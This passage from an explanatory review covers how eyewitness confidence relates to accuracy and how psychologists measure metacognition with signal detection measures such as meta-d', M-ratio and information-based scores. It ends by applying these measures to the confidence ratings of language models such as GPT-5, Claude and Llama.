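| AUROC for suspect identifications, from three confidence levels | 0.61 | 0.55 |

High confidence was more common after positive feedback than after negative feedback, by a factor of about one and a half among correct identifications and nearly three among identifications of innocent suspects. The loss of resolution is smaller if picks of fillers also count as errors, with AUROC falling from 0.65 after negative feedback to 0.62 after positive feedback.

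The model explains the difference by separating witnesses who detect the culprit from those who pick someone for another reason. Let $d_P$ be the probability of detecting that the culprit is present, and $d_A$ the probability of detecting that the culprit is absent. A witness who detects neither may pick the suspect because the suspect stands out, with probability $b$, or may otherwise guess, with probability $g$. One guess in six falls on the suspect. Then

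$$P(\text{picks culprit}) = d_P + (1-d_P)\left[b + (1-b)\frac{g}{6}\right]$$

$$P(\text{picks innocent suspect}) = (1-d_A)\left[b + (1-b)\frac{g}{6}\right]$$

The estimates were 0.30 for $d_P$, 0.06 for both $d_A$ and $b$, and about 0.55 for $g$. With these values, about three quarters of culprit identifications come from detection, but no identifications of innocent suspects do.

Feedback affected witnesses' confidence much less when they had detected the culprit's presence or absence than when they had guessed. High confidence was 72% as likely after negative feedback as after positive feedback for detections, but only 24% as likely for guesses. Bell and colleagues suggest that people rely more on outside cues when they have no relevant memory. Every identification of an innocent suspect comes from a witness without such a memory, so feedback has the most influence on confidence in these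 serious errors.

The experiment had no condition without feedback, so it does not show how much the positive message raised confidence and how much the negative one lowered it. Each participant also saw both messages, which may have made the contrast stronger than it would be for a witness who hears a single comment.

### Lineups in which the suspect stands out

A lineup is unfair if the suspect resembles the culprit noticeably more than the fillers do. Witnesses then pick the suspect more often and with more confidence, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Wixted and Wells review two studies that compared fair and unfair lineups. In Wetmore and colleagues (2015), suspect identifications at the highest of seven confidence ratings were 100% accurate with fair lineups and 80% accurate with unfair ones. In Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016), the culprit had a distinctive feature, such as a black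 eye. High-confidence identifications were about 66% accurate when only the suspect in the lineup had that feature, compared with 86% when everyone had it or the researchers had concealed it.

Unfair lineups clearly make high confidence less trustworthy, and Bell and colleagues' model suggests that they also harm resolution. Bell and colleagues tried to make their lineups fair, and $b$ was only 0.06. Yet the model's equations imply that bias produced about 40% of the identifications of innocent suspects and only about 10% of the identifications of culprits. These biased choices were more likely than guesses to be made with high confidence. An unfair lineup therefore adds confident errors, while most witnesses who pick the culprit would have been confident anyway.

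Witnesses seem to judge a face partly by comparing it with the others in the lineup. Charman, Wells and Joy (2011) found that adding fillers who looked nothing like the culprit made witnesses more confident when they picked an innocent person who resembled the culprit. Wixted and Wells call this the "dud effect". The extra faces make the suspect look like a better match, though they provide no evidence about whether the suspect is guilty.

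Police can create this problem without meaning to. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault committed by another man who looked strikingly like him. He became a suspect because he resembled a sketch made with the victim's help. Anyone police find this way will tend to look like the culprit, even if they are innocent. If the fillers match only the victim's verbal description, the suspect will stand out, so Wixted and Wells recommend choosing fillers who also resemble the sketch. The same applies when police find a suspect from a surveillance image.

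### Administrators who know the suspect

An officer who knows which person is the suspect can give feedback without saying anything. Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001), in *Lineup Administrators' Expectations*, randomly assigned 104 students to be witnesses or interviewers, in 52 pairs. Only the witness watched a video of a theft. In three of the four conditions, the experimenter told the interviewer that the thief was at a particular position in the lineup, although the thief was not in it.

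The interviewers followed a script and had instructions not to give feedback. Even so, witnesses who picked the person their interviewer believed was the thief were much more confident than witnesses whose interviewer had no expectation. Video recordings showed that the interviewers' nonverbal behaviour after the witness's choice depended on what they expected. None of the interviewers thought they had given feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none.

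Every witness in this experiment was wrong, so it shows that a nod or a smile inflated the confidence of mistaken witnesses, but not whether it would have affected accurate ones less. It probably would have, if these gestures work like spoken feedback. The officer's reaction depends on whether the witness picked the suspect, so picking an innocent suspect gets the same reaction as picking a guilty one.

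In a second experiment, Garrioch and Brimacombe showed the witnesses' recorded testimony to 80 mock jurors, who found all the witnesses equally credible despite their different levels of confidence. This suggests that inflated confidence does not always persuade jurors, although only two jurors saw each witness.

The usual remedy is double-blind testing. A cheaper method is to put the photographs in folders and shuffle them, so the officer cannot tell which one the witness is looking at. Neither method is certain to work. *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses' Identification Decisions and Confidence* (2021) reports evidence that an administrator can still contaminate the results of a supposedly double-blind lineup.

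### Repeated identifications and the Cotton case

A witness may see the same suspect in a photo lineup, then in a live lineup, and then in court. Each time the face becomes more familiar, and the witness may mistake this familiarity for a memory of the crime. Lin, Strube and Roediger (2019), in *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification*, note that the suspect is often the only person who appears in both lineups. Witnesses also tend to stick to their first choice even when it is wrong.

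Wixted and Wells describe the effect of repeated viewing with their signal detection model. At the first test, witnesses in the model pick a guilty suspect in 63% of cases and an innocent one in 15%, at any level of confidence. If repeated viewing strengthened the match equally for guilty and innocent suspects until all these identifications reached high confidence, high-confidence accuracy would fall from 95% to 63/78, or 81%.

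Raising everyone's confidence by the same amount should harm only calibration, as long as there is room left on the scale. In this example there isn't enough room, so the increase merges the high-, medium- and low-confidence groups. Those groups were 95%, 76% and 59% accurate, so merging them also lowers resolution.

The case of Ronald Cotton combined several of these problems. Jennifer Thompson, who had been raped, looked at a photo lineup in which every man was a suspect, so any choice would have incriminated someone. She hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." The police gave her feedback that confirmed her choice, and she later saw Cotton again in a live lineup. The real rapist, Bobby Poole, was in neither lineup. By the trial in 1985 she was confident, and Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 Thompson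 wrote that she had been "completely confident" at the photo lineup.

The witness's first answer gave a useful warning, but she later remembered the answer without that warning, even though she was not lying. Witnesses can also become more confident without seeing the suspect again, for example when they prepare for cross-examination. Rehearsal probably makes a memory more vivid and easier to recall, whether or not it is true.

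### Forecasts made before the test

Police at a crime scene often ask witnesses whether they could recognise the culprit again. Witnesses answer before any lineup or feedback that could distort their later confidence. Nguyen, Abed and Pezdek (2018), in *Postdictive confidence (but not predictive confidence) predicts eyewitness memory accuracy*, compared these early predictions with later confidence in two online experiments with 191 and 198 white participants in the United States.

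Participants saw 20 faces, half white and half black, for three seconds each. For each face they rated how likely they were to recognise it later, on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 20. One group made this forecast immediately and the other after a 30-second distracting task. Both groups then saw 40 faces, including new photographs of the original 20 people, and decided whether they had seen each person before. After each decision they rated their confidence on the same scale.

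| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces recognised after a forecast of 80 or 100, made immediately | 56% | 60% |
| Faces recognised after a forecast of 80 or 100, made after 30 seconds | 70% | 69% |
| "Seen before" answers that were right, at 100% confidence | 89% | 93% |
| Change in the odds of recognition per step of forecast | × 1.07 | × 1.19 |
| Change in the odds of recognition per step of later confidence | × 1.60 | × 1.48 |

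The first three rows are not quite comparable. Forecasts exist only for faces that participants had studied, so their accuracy is the share of those faces that participants recognised. The accuracy of later confidence also takes into account new faces that participants wrongly thought they had seen. The last two rows make a fairer comparison because they come from a single statistical model of the studied faces. For later confidence, the odds of recognition were about 10 and 7 times as high at the top of the scale as at the bottom, but for forecasts they were only about 1.4 and 2.3 times as high.

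Immediate forecasts were especially poor. In the first experiment, participants who made them recognised 54% of all the studied faces and only 56% of those they had felt sure they would recognise. Forecasts made after a 30-second wait were better in that experiment and, less clearly, in the second.

A forecast lacks the evidence that comes from trying to recognise the face. At the test, a witness compares a face with memory and can notice how strong the match is and how easily it came. Just after seeing the face, the witness still has it in short-term memory, where it may seem vivid even if it will soon fade. A delay helps because the witness then has to retrieve the face from long-term memory, which is closer to what the test requires. Even then, the witness may not search memory thoroughly and will forget more before the test. Nguyen and colleagues offer these as possible explanations and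 did not test them directly.

In a real case, a forecast also cannot indicate whether the police have arrested the right person, because a witness who says "I could recognise him" has not yet seen the suspect. At best, the forecast helps to distinguish witnesses with good memories from those with poor ones. Confidence after the lineup can also reflect how well the suspect matches the witness's memory.

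Participants' later confidence also adjusted better to difficult faces than their forecasts did. They were worse at recognising black faces, but when they were completely confident, they were about equally accurate for both races. In the second experiment, when participants gave high forecasts, they later recognised 70% of white faces and 59% of black ones.

Other studies mostly agree that forecasts predict accuracy poorly. Cutler and Penrod's 1989 meta-analysis of nine studies found that forecasts were only weakly correlated with accuracy, and less so than confidence stated later. In *Improving face identification of mask-wearing individuals*, suspect identifications were about equally accurate whether witnesses had given a low or a high forecast. But Molinaro, Charman and Wylie (2021) point out that witnesses in such experiments usually all have the same view of the culprit, so their forecasts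 vary little, which would hide any relationship with accuracy. Forecasts might be more useful in real crimes, where one witness may be next to the culprit and another across the street.

Confidence can also be uninformative when people answer from memory. Smith and colleagues showed 96 students slides of a car accident, then asked them two-choice questions about the details and had them rate their confidence after each answer. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy within one person was only 0.17. The students' ratings varied widely, so a narrow range of confidence does not explain the weak correlation. They were more confident in answers that came quickly (a correlation of −0.27 between confidence and response time), but speed had almost no relationship with accuracy (−0.09), so it would have been a poor basis for their confidence.

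### Numbers or words

Thompson expressed her doubt in words, not as a percentage. Official advice used to favour recording a witness's own words, while more recent advice favours a scale. Arndorfer and Charman (2022), in *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, tested whether the choice matters. They gave 634 participants 16 lineups each and randomly assigned them to rate their confidence on a numerical scale, on a verbal scale or in their own words. Confidence predicted accuracy in all three groups, and neither calibration curves nor CAC analysis showed a difference between them. The few earlier studies had found no significant difference either.

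The main argument for a scale is that people may interpret a witness's words differently. A detective may hear "I think this is the guy" as a clear identification, while a defence lawyer hears doubt. Arndorfer and Charman accept that this may be a reason to prefer scales, even though a witness's own words are just as informative about accuracy.

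## How do psychologists measure knowledge of one's own errors?

An eyewitness usually makes one identification, so eyewitness research compares the confidence of different people. Psychologists who study metacognition, which is knowledge of one's own mental performance, have each person answer hundreds of similar questions and rate their confidence in every answer. They can then measure how well one person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This measure depends heavily on how hard the questions were, and much of the field's work on measurement tries to remove that influence, usually with signal detection theory.

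### Evidence, criterion and d'

Suppose an observer briefly sees a grid of Xs and Os and has to say which letter is more common. Signal detection theory assumes that the observer's evidence from each grid is a single number, positive if it favours O and negative if it favours X. Perception is noisy, so similar grids produce different amounts of evidence. Over many trials, the evidence forms a bell curve around a positive value for grids with more Os, and an equally wide bell curve around a negative value for grids with more Xs. The curves overlap, so a grid with more Xs sometimes produces evidence for O.

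The observer answers "O" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion, $c$. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is $d'$ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the observer can tell the two kinds of grid apart. Researchers cannot observe the evidence, but they can estimate both quantities from the hit rate (HR), which is the share of O grids that the observer calls "O", and the false alarm rate (FAR), which is the share of X grids that the observer calls "O":

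$$d' = z(\mathrm{HR}) - z(\mathrm{FAR}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(\mathrm{HR}) + z(\mathrm{FAR})\bigr]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. An observer with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16 has a $d'$ of 1 − (−1), or 2, and a criterion of 0. If this observer becomes reluctant to say "O", the rates might fall to 0.69 and 0.07. Accuracy drops from 84% to 81%, but $d'$ is still about 2, because the observer sees the grids just as well as before and only the criterion has changed, to 0.5.

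### A type-2 ROC curve from 100 answers

Choosing between X and O is the type-1 task. Rating confidence in that choice is the type-2 task, where the two classes are right and wrong answers. The type-2 hit rate is the share of right answers that receive high confidence, and the type-2 false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that do.

Suppose the observer with a $d'$ of 2 gives 100 answers, of which 84 are right:

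| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of right answers at this level or higher | Share of wrong answers at this level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 42 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 21 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Low | 21 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Each row gives one point on the type-2 ROC curve, with the share of wrong answers on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. The curve starts at (0, 0), where no answer counts as confident, and passes through (0.25, 0.50) and (0.5625, 0.75) to (1, 1). Straight lines between the points divide the area under it into three strips. The area of each is its width times its average height:

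$$0.25 \times \frac{0 + 0.50}{2} \;+\; 0.3125 \times \frac{0.50 + 0.75}{2} \;+\; 0.4375 \times \frac{0.75 + 1}{2} \;\approx\; 0.64$$

This area is the AUROC of the confidence ratings, and the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) marks its chance level of 0.5.

Older studies of metacognition mostly used correlations between confidence and accuracy. Fleming and Lau object that these correlations also change with a person's general willingness to give high ratings. Someone too modest to ever report high confidence may seem to have no insight. The area under the type-2 ROC curve should avoid this problem because it covers every cut-off between high and low confidence.

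### Why easier tasks give higher scores

Signal detection theory also implies that an observer should be more confident the further the evidence lies from the criterion, because evidence far from the criterion is unlikely to have come from the wrong kind of grid. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, work through a case in which $d'$ is 2, the criterion is 0, and the observer reports high confidence whenever the evidence is above 1 or below −1. The observer then reports high confidence in 59% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones.

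In the same model, the type-2 area depends strongly on the task. An ideal observer bases confidence on exactly the same evidence as the answer and reports it on a very fine scale. When $d'$ is 2, this observer gets 84% of answers right and has a type-2 area of 0.80. With harder grids that lower $d'$ to 1, accuracy falls to 69% and the area to 0.66. When $d'$ is 0, every right answer is a lucky guess, so nothing in the evidence distinguishes it from a wrong one and the area is 0.5. Two people who use their evidence equally well can therefore get very different scores if one of them has easier grids.

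This is a flaw for some purposes but not others. Someone who has to decide which answers to trust is worse off with an area of 0.66, whatever the reason. But a researcher who wants to know whether a brain injury has damaged a patient's insight needs to rule out that the patient only found the task harder.

Applying the formula for $d'$ to the type-2 rates gives a result that depends partly on the observer's caution. The formula assumes two equal bell curves, which the evidence for right and wrong answers does not form. For the ideal observer with a $d'$ of 2, the formula gives 1.12 if high confidence starts 0.5 from the criterion, 1.30 if it starts 1 away, and 1.50 if it starts 2 away, even though the observer's insight is the same in all three cases.

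### Meta-d' and M-ratio

Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed a way around this problem in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*. If $d'$ and the criterion determine an ideal observer's type-2 curve, an observed type-2 curve must also correspond to some value of $d'$.

For an observer with a criterion of 0 who reports high confidence when the evidence is more than $t$ from it, the type-2 rates are

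$$\mathrm{HR}_2 = \frac{\Phi(d'/2 - t)}{\Phi(d'/2)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{FAR}_2 = \frac{\Phi(-d'/2 - t)}{\Phi(-d'/2)}$$

where $\Phi$, the inverse of $z$, gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The denominators are the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. The numerators are the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer with high confidence. Changing $t$ while holding $d'$ constant traces out a curve, and each $d'$ has its own.

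The next step is to find the $d'$ whose curve best fits the observer's confidence ratings. In the example above, the observer gave high confidence to 50% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. An ideal observer with a $d'$ of 2 who also gave high confidence to 50% of right answers would give it to only 9% of wrong ones. With a $d'$ of 1, the figure would be 26%, close to the observer's 25%. The point for high and medium confidence together gives nearly the same result. The best-fitting $d'$, called meta-$d'$, is therefore about 1.

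Both quantities have the same units, so dividing one by the other gives the M-ratio:

$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

The observer's answers reflect a $d'$ of 2, but the confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1. Psychologists call the ratio of the second value to the first, here 0.5, metacognitive efficiency.

In practice, a computer program fits all the ratings at once, with separate confidence thresholds for the two answers because people may be more willing to express confidence in one than in the other. Maniscalco and Lau show that uneven thresholds can lower the type-2 hit rate from 0.59 to 0.54 at the same false alarm rate, even though the evidence is no worse. Meta-$d'$ attributes this drop to a difference in caution rather than a loss of insight.

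An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as the evidence behind the answers allows. An observer with this ratio may still miss many errors, since an ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1 has an M-ratio of 1 but a type-2 area of only 0.66. An M-ratio below 1 suggests that confidence did not reflect all of the evidence. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, simulated an observer with a $d'$ of 2 and added noise only to the evidence used for confidence. This left accuracy unchanged but lowered the M-ratio to about 0.64. Confidence thresholds that drift from trial to trial also lower the M-ratio, and meta-$d'$ cannot distinguish the two causes.

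### How M-ratio can exceed 1

People sometimes realise just after answering that they have made a mistake. Their confidence rating can then reflect evidence that arrived too late to change the answer, so it can be more informative than the answer itself. Fleming also mentions hunches and knowledge of other things that affect performance as information that confidence can draw on.

*Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) simulated observers with a $d'$ of 1 who rated their confidence using a blurred copy of the original evidence and a separate signal about the correct answer. The M-ratio was 1.7 when the separate signal was very noisy and 4.5 when it was clear.

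A high M-ratio can also come from questions of uneven difficulty. As an extreme example, suppose that 68 of 100 grids are so lopsided that nobody could get them wrong, and the other 32 are so evenly balanced that the observer has to guess. The observer gets 84 right, just like an observer with a $d'$ of 2. If the observer is confident about the easy grids and unsure about the others, the type-2 area is 0.90, well above the theoretical maximum of 0.80 for a $d'$ of 2. The observer can reach this score without any special insight, just by noticing which grids are easy.

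Many experiments adjust the difficulty as they go along to keep everyone at about the same accuracy. Katyal and Fleming (2024) note in *The future of metacognition research* that this procedure can inflate M-ratio, because the varying difficulty gives participants a clue to which of their answers are right. The inflation may differ between people. If patients lose concentration more often than healthy volunteers, the procedure will change the difficulty more for them and may inflate their scores more.

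### Seventeen measures compared

In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on six datasets from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments. All six used visual tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding which letter was more common or which square held more dots. Together, after exclusions, they included 1,072 people, who each completed 210 to 4,900 trials.

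Five of the measures were meta-$d'$, the type-2 area, two correlations between confidence and accuracy (phi, an ordinary correlation, and gamma, a rank correlation), and the difference between average confidence on right and wrong answers. Rahnev obtained ten more corrected measures by taking the value that signal detection theory predicts for each of these five, given the observer's $d'$ and criterion, and either dividing the measure by it or subtracting it. For meta-$d'$ the predicted value is $d'$, so division gives the M-ratio. The last two measures came from explicit models of how people form confidence. Meta-noise is the amount of noise in a person's confidence thresholds, and meta-uncertainty is how unsure people are about the noise in their own evidence.

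To check that the measures respond to the quality of confidence, Rahnev altered 2, 4 or 6% of trials, lowering confidence by one point if the answer was right and raising it by one point if the answer was wrong. All 17 measures fell, as any useful measure should. In the dataset with 3,000 trials per person, average meta-$d'$ fell from 1.14 to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72, respectively. The test also shows how noisy the measures are. Altering 2% of trials lowered the scores by about one standard deviation when Rahnev computed them from 400 trials, but by only a third of one when he used 50. Most measures were about equally precise, but meta-uncertainty was only a little over half as precise as the rest.

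The measures differed much more in how much they changed with difficulty. The table gives each measure's average change from the hardest to the easiest condition in three datasets, as a standardised effect size (Cohen's $d$), where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. An ideal measure would score 0.

| Measure | Uncorrected | Divided by prediction | Prediction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-$d'$ | 2.47 | −0.18 (M-ratio) | −0.58 |
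| Type-2 area | 2.29 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Phi | 1.34 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Difference in average confidence | 1.81 | −0.23 | −0.55 |

All the uncorrected measures rose steeply as the task got easier. Dividing by the prediction removed most of this effect, though scores then fell slightly as the task got easier. Subtracting it overcorrected more. Meta-noise (−0.29) and meta-uncertainty (0.06) also did well, but meta-uncertainty is noisy, which makes any effect harder to detect and may partly explain its good result.

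Overall confidence also affected the measures, though less than difficulty did. Rahnev merged either the two lowest or the two highest points of each rating scale, which made the same answers look less or more confident. The type-2 area, which in theory does not depend on overall confidence, was higher in the more confident version, with an effect size of 0.51. The effect size for M-ratio was 0.27. None of the measures depended strongly on a preference for one answer over the other, but the experiment that tested this had only ten participants.

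### Problems with M-ratio

Guggenmos (2021) found in *Measuring metacognitive performance* that M-ratio is not fully independent of performance. In data from 6,912 people in the Confidence Database, M-ratio declined slightly as $d'$ rose. Simulated observers with noisy confidence showed the same decline, and their M-ratio also fell towards zero as their accuracy approached chance. Some of the relationship in real people could be genuine, for instance if those who put more effort into the task have less attention left for judging their answers. But the simulated observers had the same amount of noise in their confidence at every level of performance, which makes that explanation less necessary.

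M-ratio also produces some implausible values. Among people with at least 400 trials and performance clearly above chance, the median was about 0.8, but 2.4% had negative values and 4% had values above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, these shares were 4% and 10%. Dividing by a small $d'$ magnifies any error in $d'$, so Guggenmos recommends tasks on which people are right about 80% of the time.

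For research on differences between people, the scores also need to be repeatable. Rahnev tested this using split-half reliability, the correlation between scores from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials. Across the 17 measures, it averaged 0.86 with 100 trials in each half and 0.97 with 400, but it was only 0.42 with 50. Guggenmos had found lower split-half values for M-ratio, no more than 0.6 with fewer than 400 trials, though he called them test-retest reliability. Rahnev suggests that the difference arose because many of the earlier datasets mixed several experimental conditions. In Guggenmos's results, the average correlation was 0.83 when people reported their answer and confidence in a single response, and 0.51 when they rated confidence afterwards.

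Test-retest reliability compares scores from different days, and the results were much worse. M-ratio's reliability was only 0.42 even with 400 trials a day, where 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.16 with 50 trials. The difference in average confidence was the most reliable, at 0.75, but it depends strongly on task performance, which was itself stable from day to day (0.84 for $d'$). Its apparent reliability may therefore reflect people's skill at the task rather than their insight.

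Only one dataset, of 70 people tested over six days, had enough data for this comparison. If the result holds up, M-ratio measures fairly precisely how well someone's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones on one day, but poorly predicts how well it will do so on another. That would help explain why researchers have had trouble finding a metacognitive ability that carries over from, say, memory to vision.

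Rahnev still recommends M-ratio as the default because no other measure clearly beat it on every test. He advises researchers to use one level of difficulty, check the results with a second measure, and run at least 100 trials per person, or 400 when comparing individuals. He also warns against assuming that a ratio below 1 reflects lost evidence or that a ratio above 1 reflects extra evidence.

### Confidence as information

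M-ratio assumes two possible answers and two equally wide bell curves of evidence, which many tasks do not have. Dayan's alternative measures how much knowing a person's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether their answer is right, and it makes no assumption about how people reach their answers.

Before anyone sees the confidence rating, that uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, $s$. Its size in bits is the entropy

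$$H(r) = -s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

where $r$ stands for whether the answer is right. The entropy is 1 bit when half the answers are right and 0 when all of them are. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the confidence $c$ is $H(r \mid c)$, the average entropy within each confidence level, weighted by how often the person uses that level. The difference between the two is the information that confidence carries about correctness, which Dayan calls meta-$I$. Dividing it by the original entropy gives the share of the uncertainty that confidence removes:

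$$\text{normalised meta-}I = \frac{H(r) - H(r \mid c)}{H(r)}$$

In Dayan's worked example, a participant judged the tilt of a striped pattern 998 times and was right 855 times, so the entropy, or uncertainty about whether an answer was right, was 0.593 bits. The participant was right on 415 of 420 high-confidence answers, an entropy of 0.093 bits, and on 440 of 578 low-confidence answers, an entropy of 0.793 bits. The weighted average of these two entropies is 0.499 bits, so knowing the participant's confidence reduced the uncertainty by 0.094 bits, or 16%.

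Relabelling the confidence levels doesn't change meta-$I$ or the resolution term in the Brier score. Finer distinctions also raise meta-$I$. For example, a person who can tell answers with an 80–85% chance of being right from those with an 85–90% chance scores higher than someone who puts both in one category. Such distinctions normally don't raise M-ratio.

The normalised measure also shows that an observer with a high M-ratio can still be left with most of the uncertainty. Dayan's simulated observer with an M-ratio of 1.7 removed only 12% of the uncertainty, because the separate signal was so noisy. The observer with an M-ratio of 4.5 removed 70%.

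Small samples make the measure too high, because even random ratings partly line up with accuracy by chance. In the table of 100 answers above, confidence seems to carry 0.027 bits, or 4% of the entropy. Shuffling the ratings would still leave about 0.014 bits on average, half as much. Dayan corrects for this by subtracting the amount that remains after shuffling.

Even after dividing by the entropy, the measure still depends on task performance. An ideal observer removes about 6% of the uncertainty when $d'$ is 1 and about 19% when it is 2. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the entropy version to language models, therefore reports it alongside accuracy, AUROC and ECE. Dayan also offers a version that divides by the ideal observer's information instead. This version usually agrees closely with M-ratio,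 but it again requires the assumptions about bell curves.

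## Do these measures work on language models?

Meta-$d'$ and the M-ratio work when a language model has to choose between two answers, as participants in psychology experiments do. Most tasks people give language models don't involve such a choice, and an agent that edits files never makes one about the task as a whole. For open tasks, researchers have to use simpler measures such as AUROC. Grading errors can distort all of these measures and have already produced at least one false finding.

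### Three models on two-way choices

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They received each sentence in a new conversation and gave an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The sentiment task, where errors were rare, used 20,000 sentences, and the other two used 10,000 each.

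| Task | Model | $d'$ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

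All nine M-ratios were reliably below 1, so the ratings were less informative than an ideal observer's would have been. AUROC and M-ratio led to similar comparisons of the three models within a single task, but they diverged when Servajean and Servajean compared one model across tasks. GPT-5's M-ratio hardly changed, but its AUROC fell from 0.87 on sentiment to 0.73 on speech and writing. Across the nine results, AUROC correlated closely with $d'$ (rank correlation 0.9).

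AUROC and M-ratio ranked one pair of results in opposite orders. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on sentiment than Mistral had on speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean conclude that researchers should prefer meta-$d'$ wherever it applies. AUROC is still the better guide for a user deciding which labels to check, because DeepSeek's sentiment ratings pick out more of the errors.

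Differences in $d'$ probably don't fully explain the gap in AUROC. The models used the full confidence scale only on the sentiment task, and on the other tasks Mistral used essentially two of the five points. On a fine scale, an ideal observer would have an AUROC of about 0.83 with DeepSeek's meta-$d'$ on sentiment and about 0.77 with Mistral's on speech and writing. This difference is less than half the observed one. Most of the rest probably comes from Mistral's coarse ratings, which produce many ties.

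A second experiment tested whether a model's caution (its criterion) and its sensitivity ($d'$) can vary separately, as signal detection theory assumes. The prompt included a warning that one of the two answers would be especially risky, and the models mostly became more reluctant to give that answer. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's criterion was −0.03 without a warning and moved to −1.43 or 0.77, depending on which answer the warning concerned. In 19 of 27 comparisons $d'$ did not change significantly, but for GPT-5 on this task it differed by as much as 41%. The assumption therefore holds fairly well for these models, with exceptions.

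### Why open tasks have no M-ratio

The denominator of M-ratio is $d'$, which requires two kinds of question and two possible answers. Questions like "Which city does David Soul come from?" and requests to fix a bug don't fit this format. The model always produces some answer or patch, so there is no false alarm rate to calculate. M-ratio could apply to an agent that reviews code and must accept or reject each change, but not to one that writes the changes. Multiple-choice questions with four options are also a problem, since most of the 17 measures that Rahnev compared apply only to tasks with two options.

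Researchers can make open questions fit the formula by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus. They choose a middle level of confidence and count every answer above it as the model responding "right" and every answer below it as the model responding "wrong". The resulting hit rate and false alarm rate give a $d'$. The distance of the confidence from the middle level then serves as the rating for meta-$d'$.

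Cacioli (2026, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*) argues that this keeps the ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ near 1, because both come from the same table of confidence and correctness. If confidence forms one bell curve for right answers and an equally wide one for wrong answers, $d'$ is the distance between the curves, and meta-$d'$ is the same distance estimated at different cut-offs. The ratio is then 1 whether the curves are half a standard deviation apart, which makes confidence nearly useless, or two standard deviations apart.

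The ratio differs from 1 only when the curves have different widths. In Cacioli's data, M-ratios calculated this way had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ratio of the two widths. An earlier version of the paper used M-ratio, and replacing it reversed the direction of the comparison between models. Servajean and Servajean accept that researchers can relabel answers as correct or incorrect, but warn that the assumptions may then fail. Cacioli's objection is more serious, because the ratio is uninformative even when the assumptions hold.

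### Simpler measures for open questions

One alternative is to ask the model whether it knows the answer, then compare its replies for questions it gets right with those for questions it gets wrong. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) did this with trivia questions in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, using separate conversations to ask each question and to ask whether the model knew the answer. They calculated a type-2 $d'$ from the share of "yes" replies in each group.

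Gemini 3 Flash answered 93% of the questions correctly, and its yes-or-no judgments of whether it knew the answer matched the outcome 91% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about as accurate, but its judgments matched only 82% of the time. Gemini did better on this measure, but it would have scored 93% by saying "yes" to every question. The published figures imply that Gemini said "yes" on 88% of the questions it got wrong, while Claude did so on 53%. Claude also said "no" on more of the questions it got right (16% against 3%). Overall, Claude's judgments separated right answers from wrong ones better, with a type-2 $d'$ of 0.95 compared with Gemini's 0.68.

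Type-2 $d'$ still depends partly on how cautious the model is. Park and colleagues also calculated AUROC for the open-weight models they trained, using the probability each model gave to "yes" rather than the reply alone.

Cacioli instead used Dayan's normalised information, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. The study tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, both sets of factual questions, at seven temperatures, for 224,000 answers in total. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. Cacioli grouped confidence into eight levels and subtracted the information that remained after shuffling.

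On TriviaQA, the four models' confidence removed between 15.1% and 30.0% of the uncertainty. The more it removed, the more a model's accuracy rose when it answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy rose from 48% to 74%, and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 63% to 80%. AUROC, a simpler measure, ranked the four models in the same order and would have led to the same choice.

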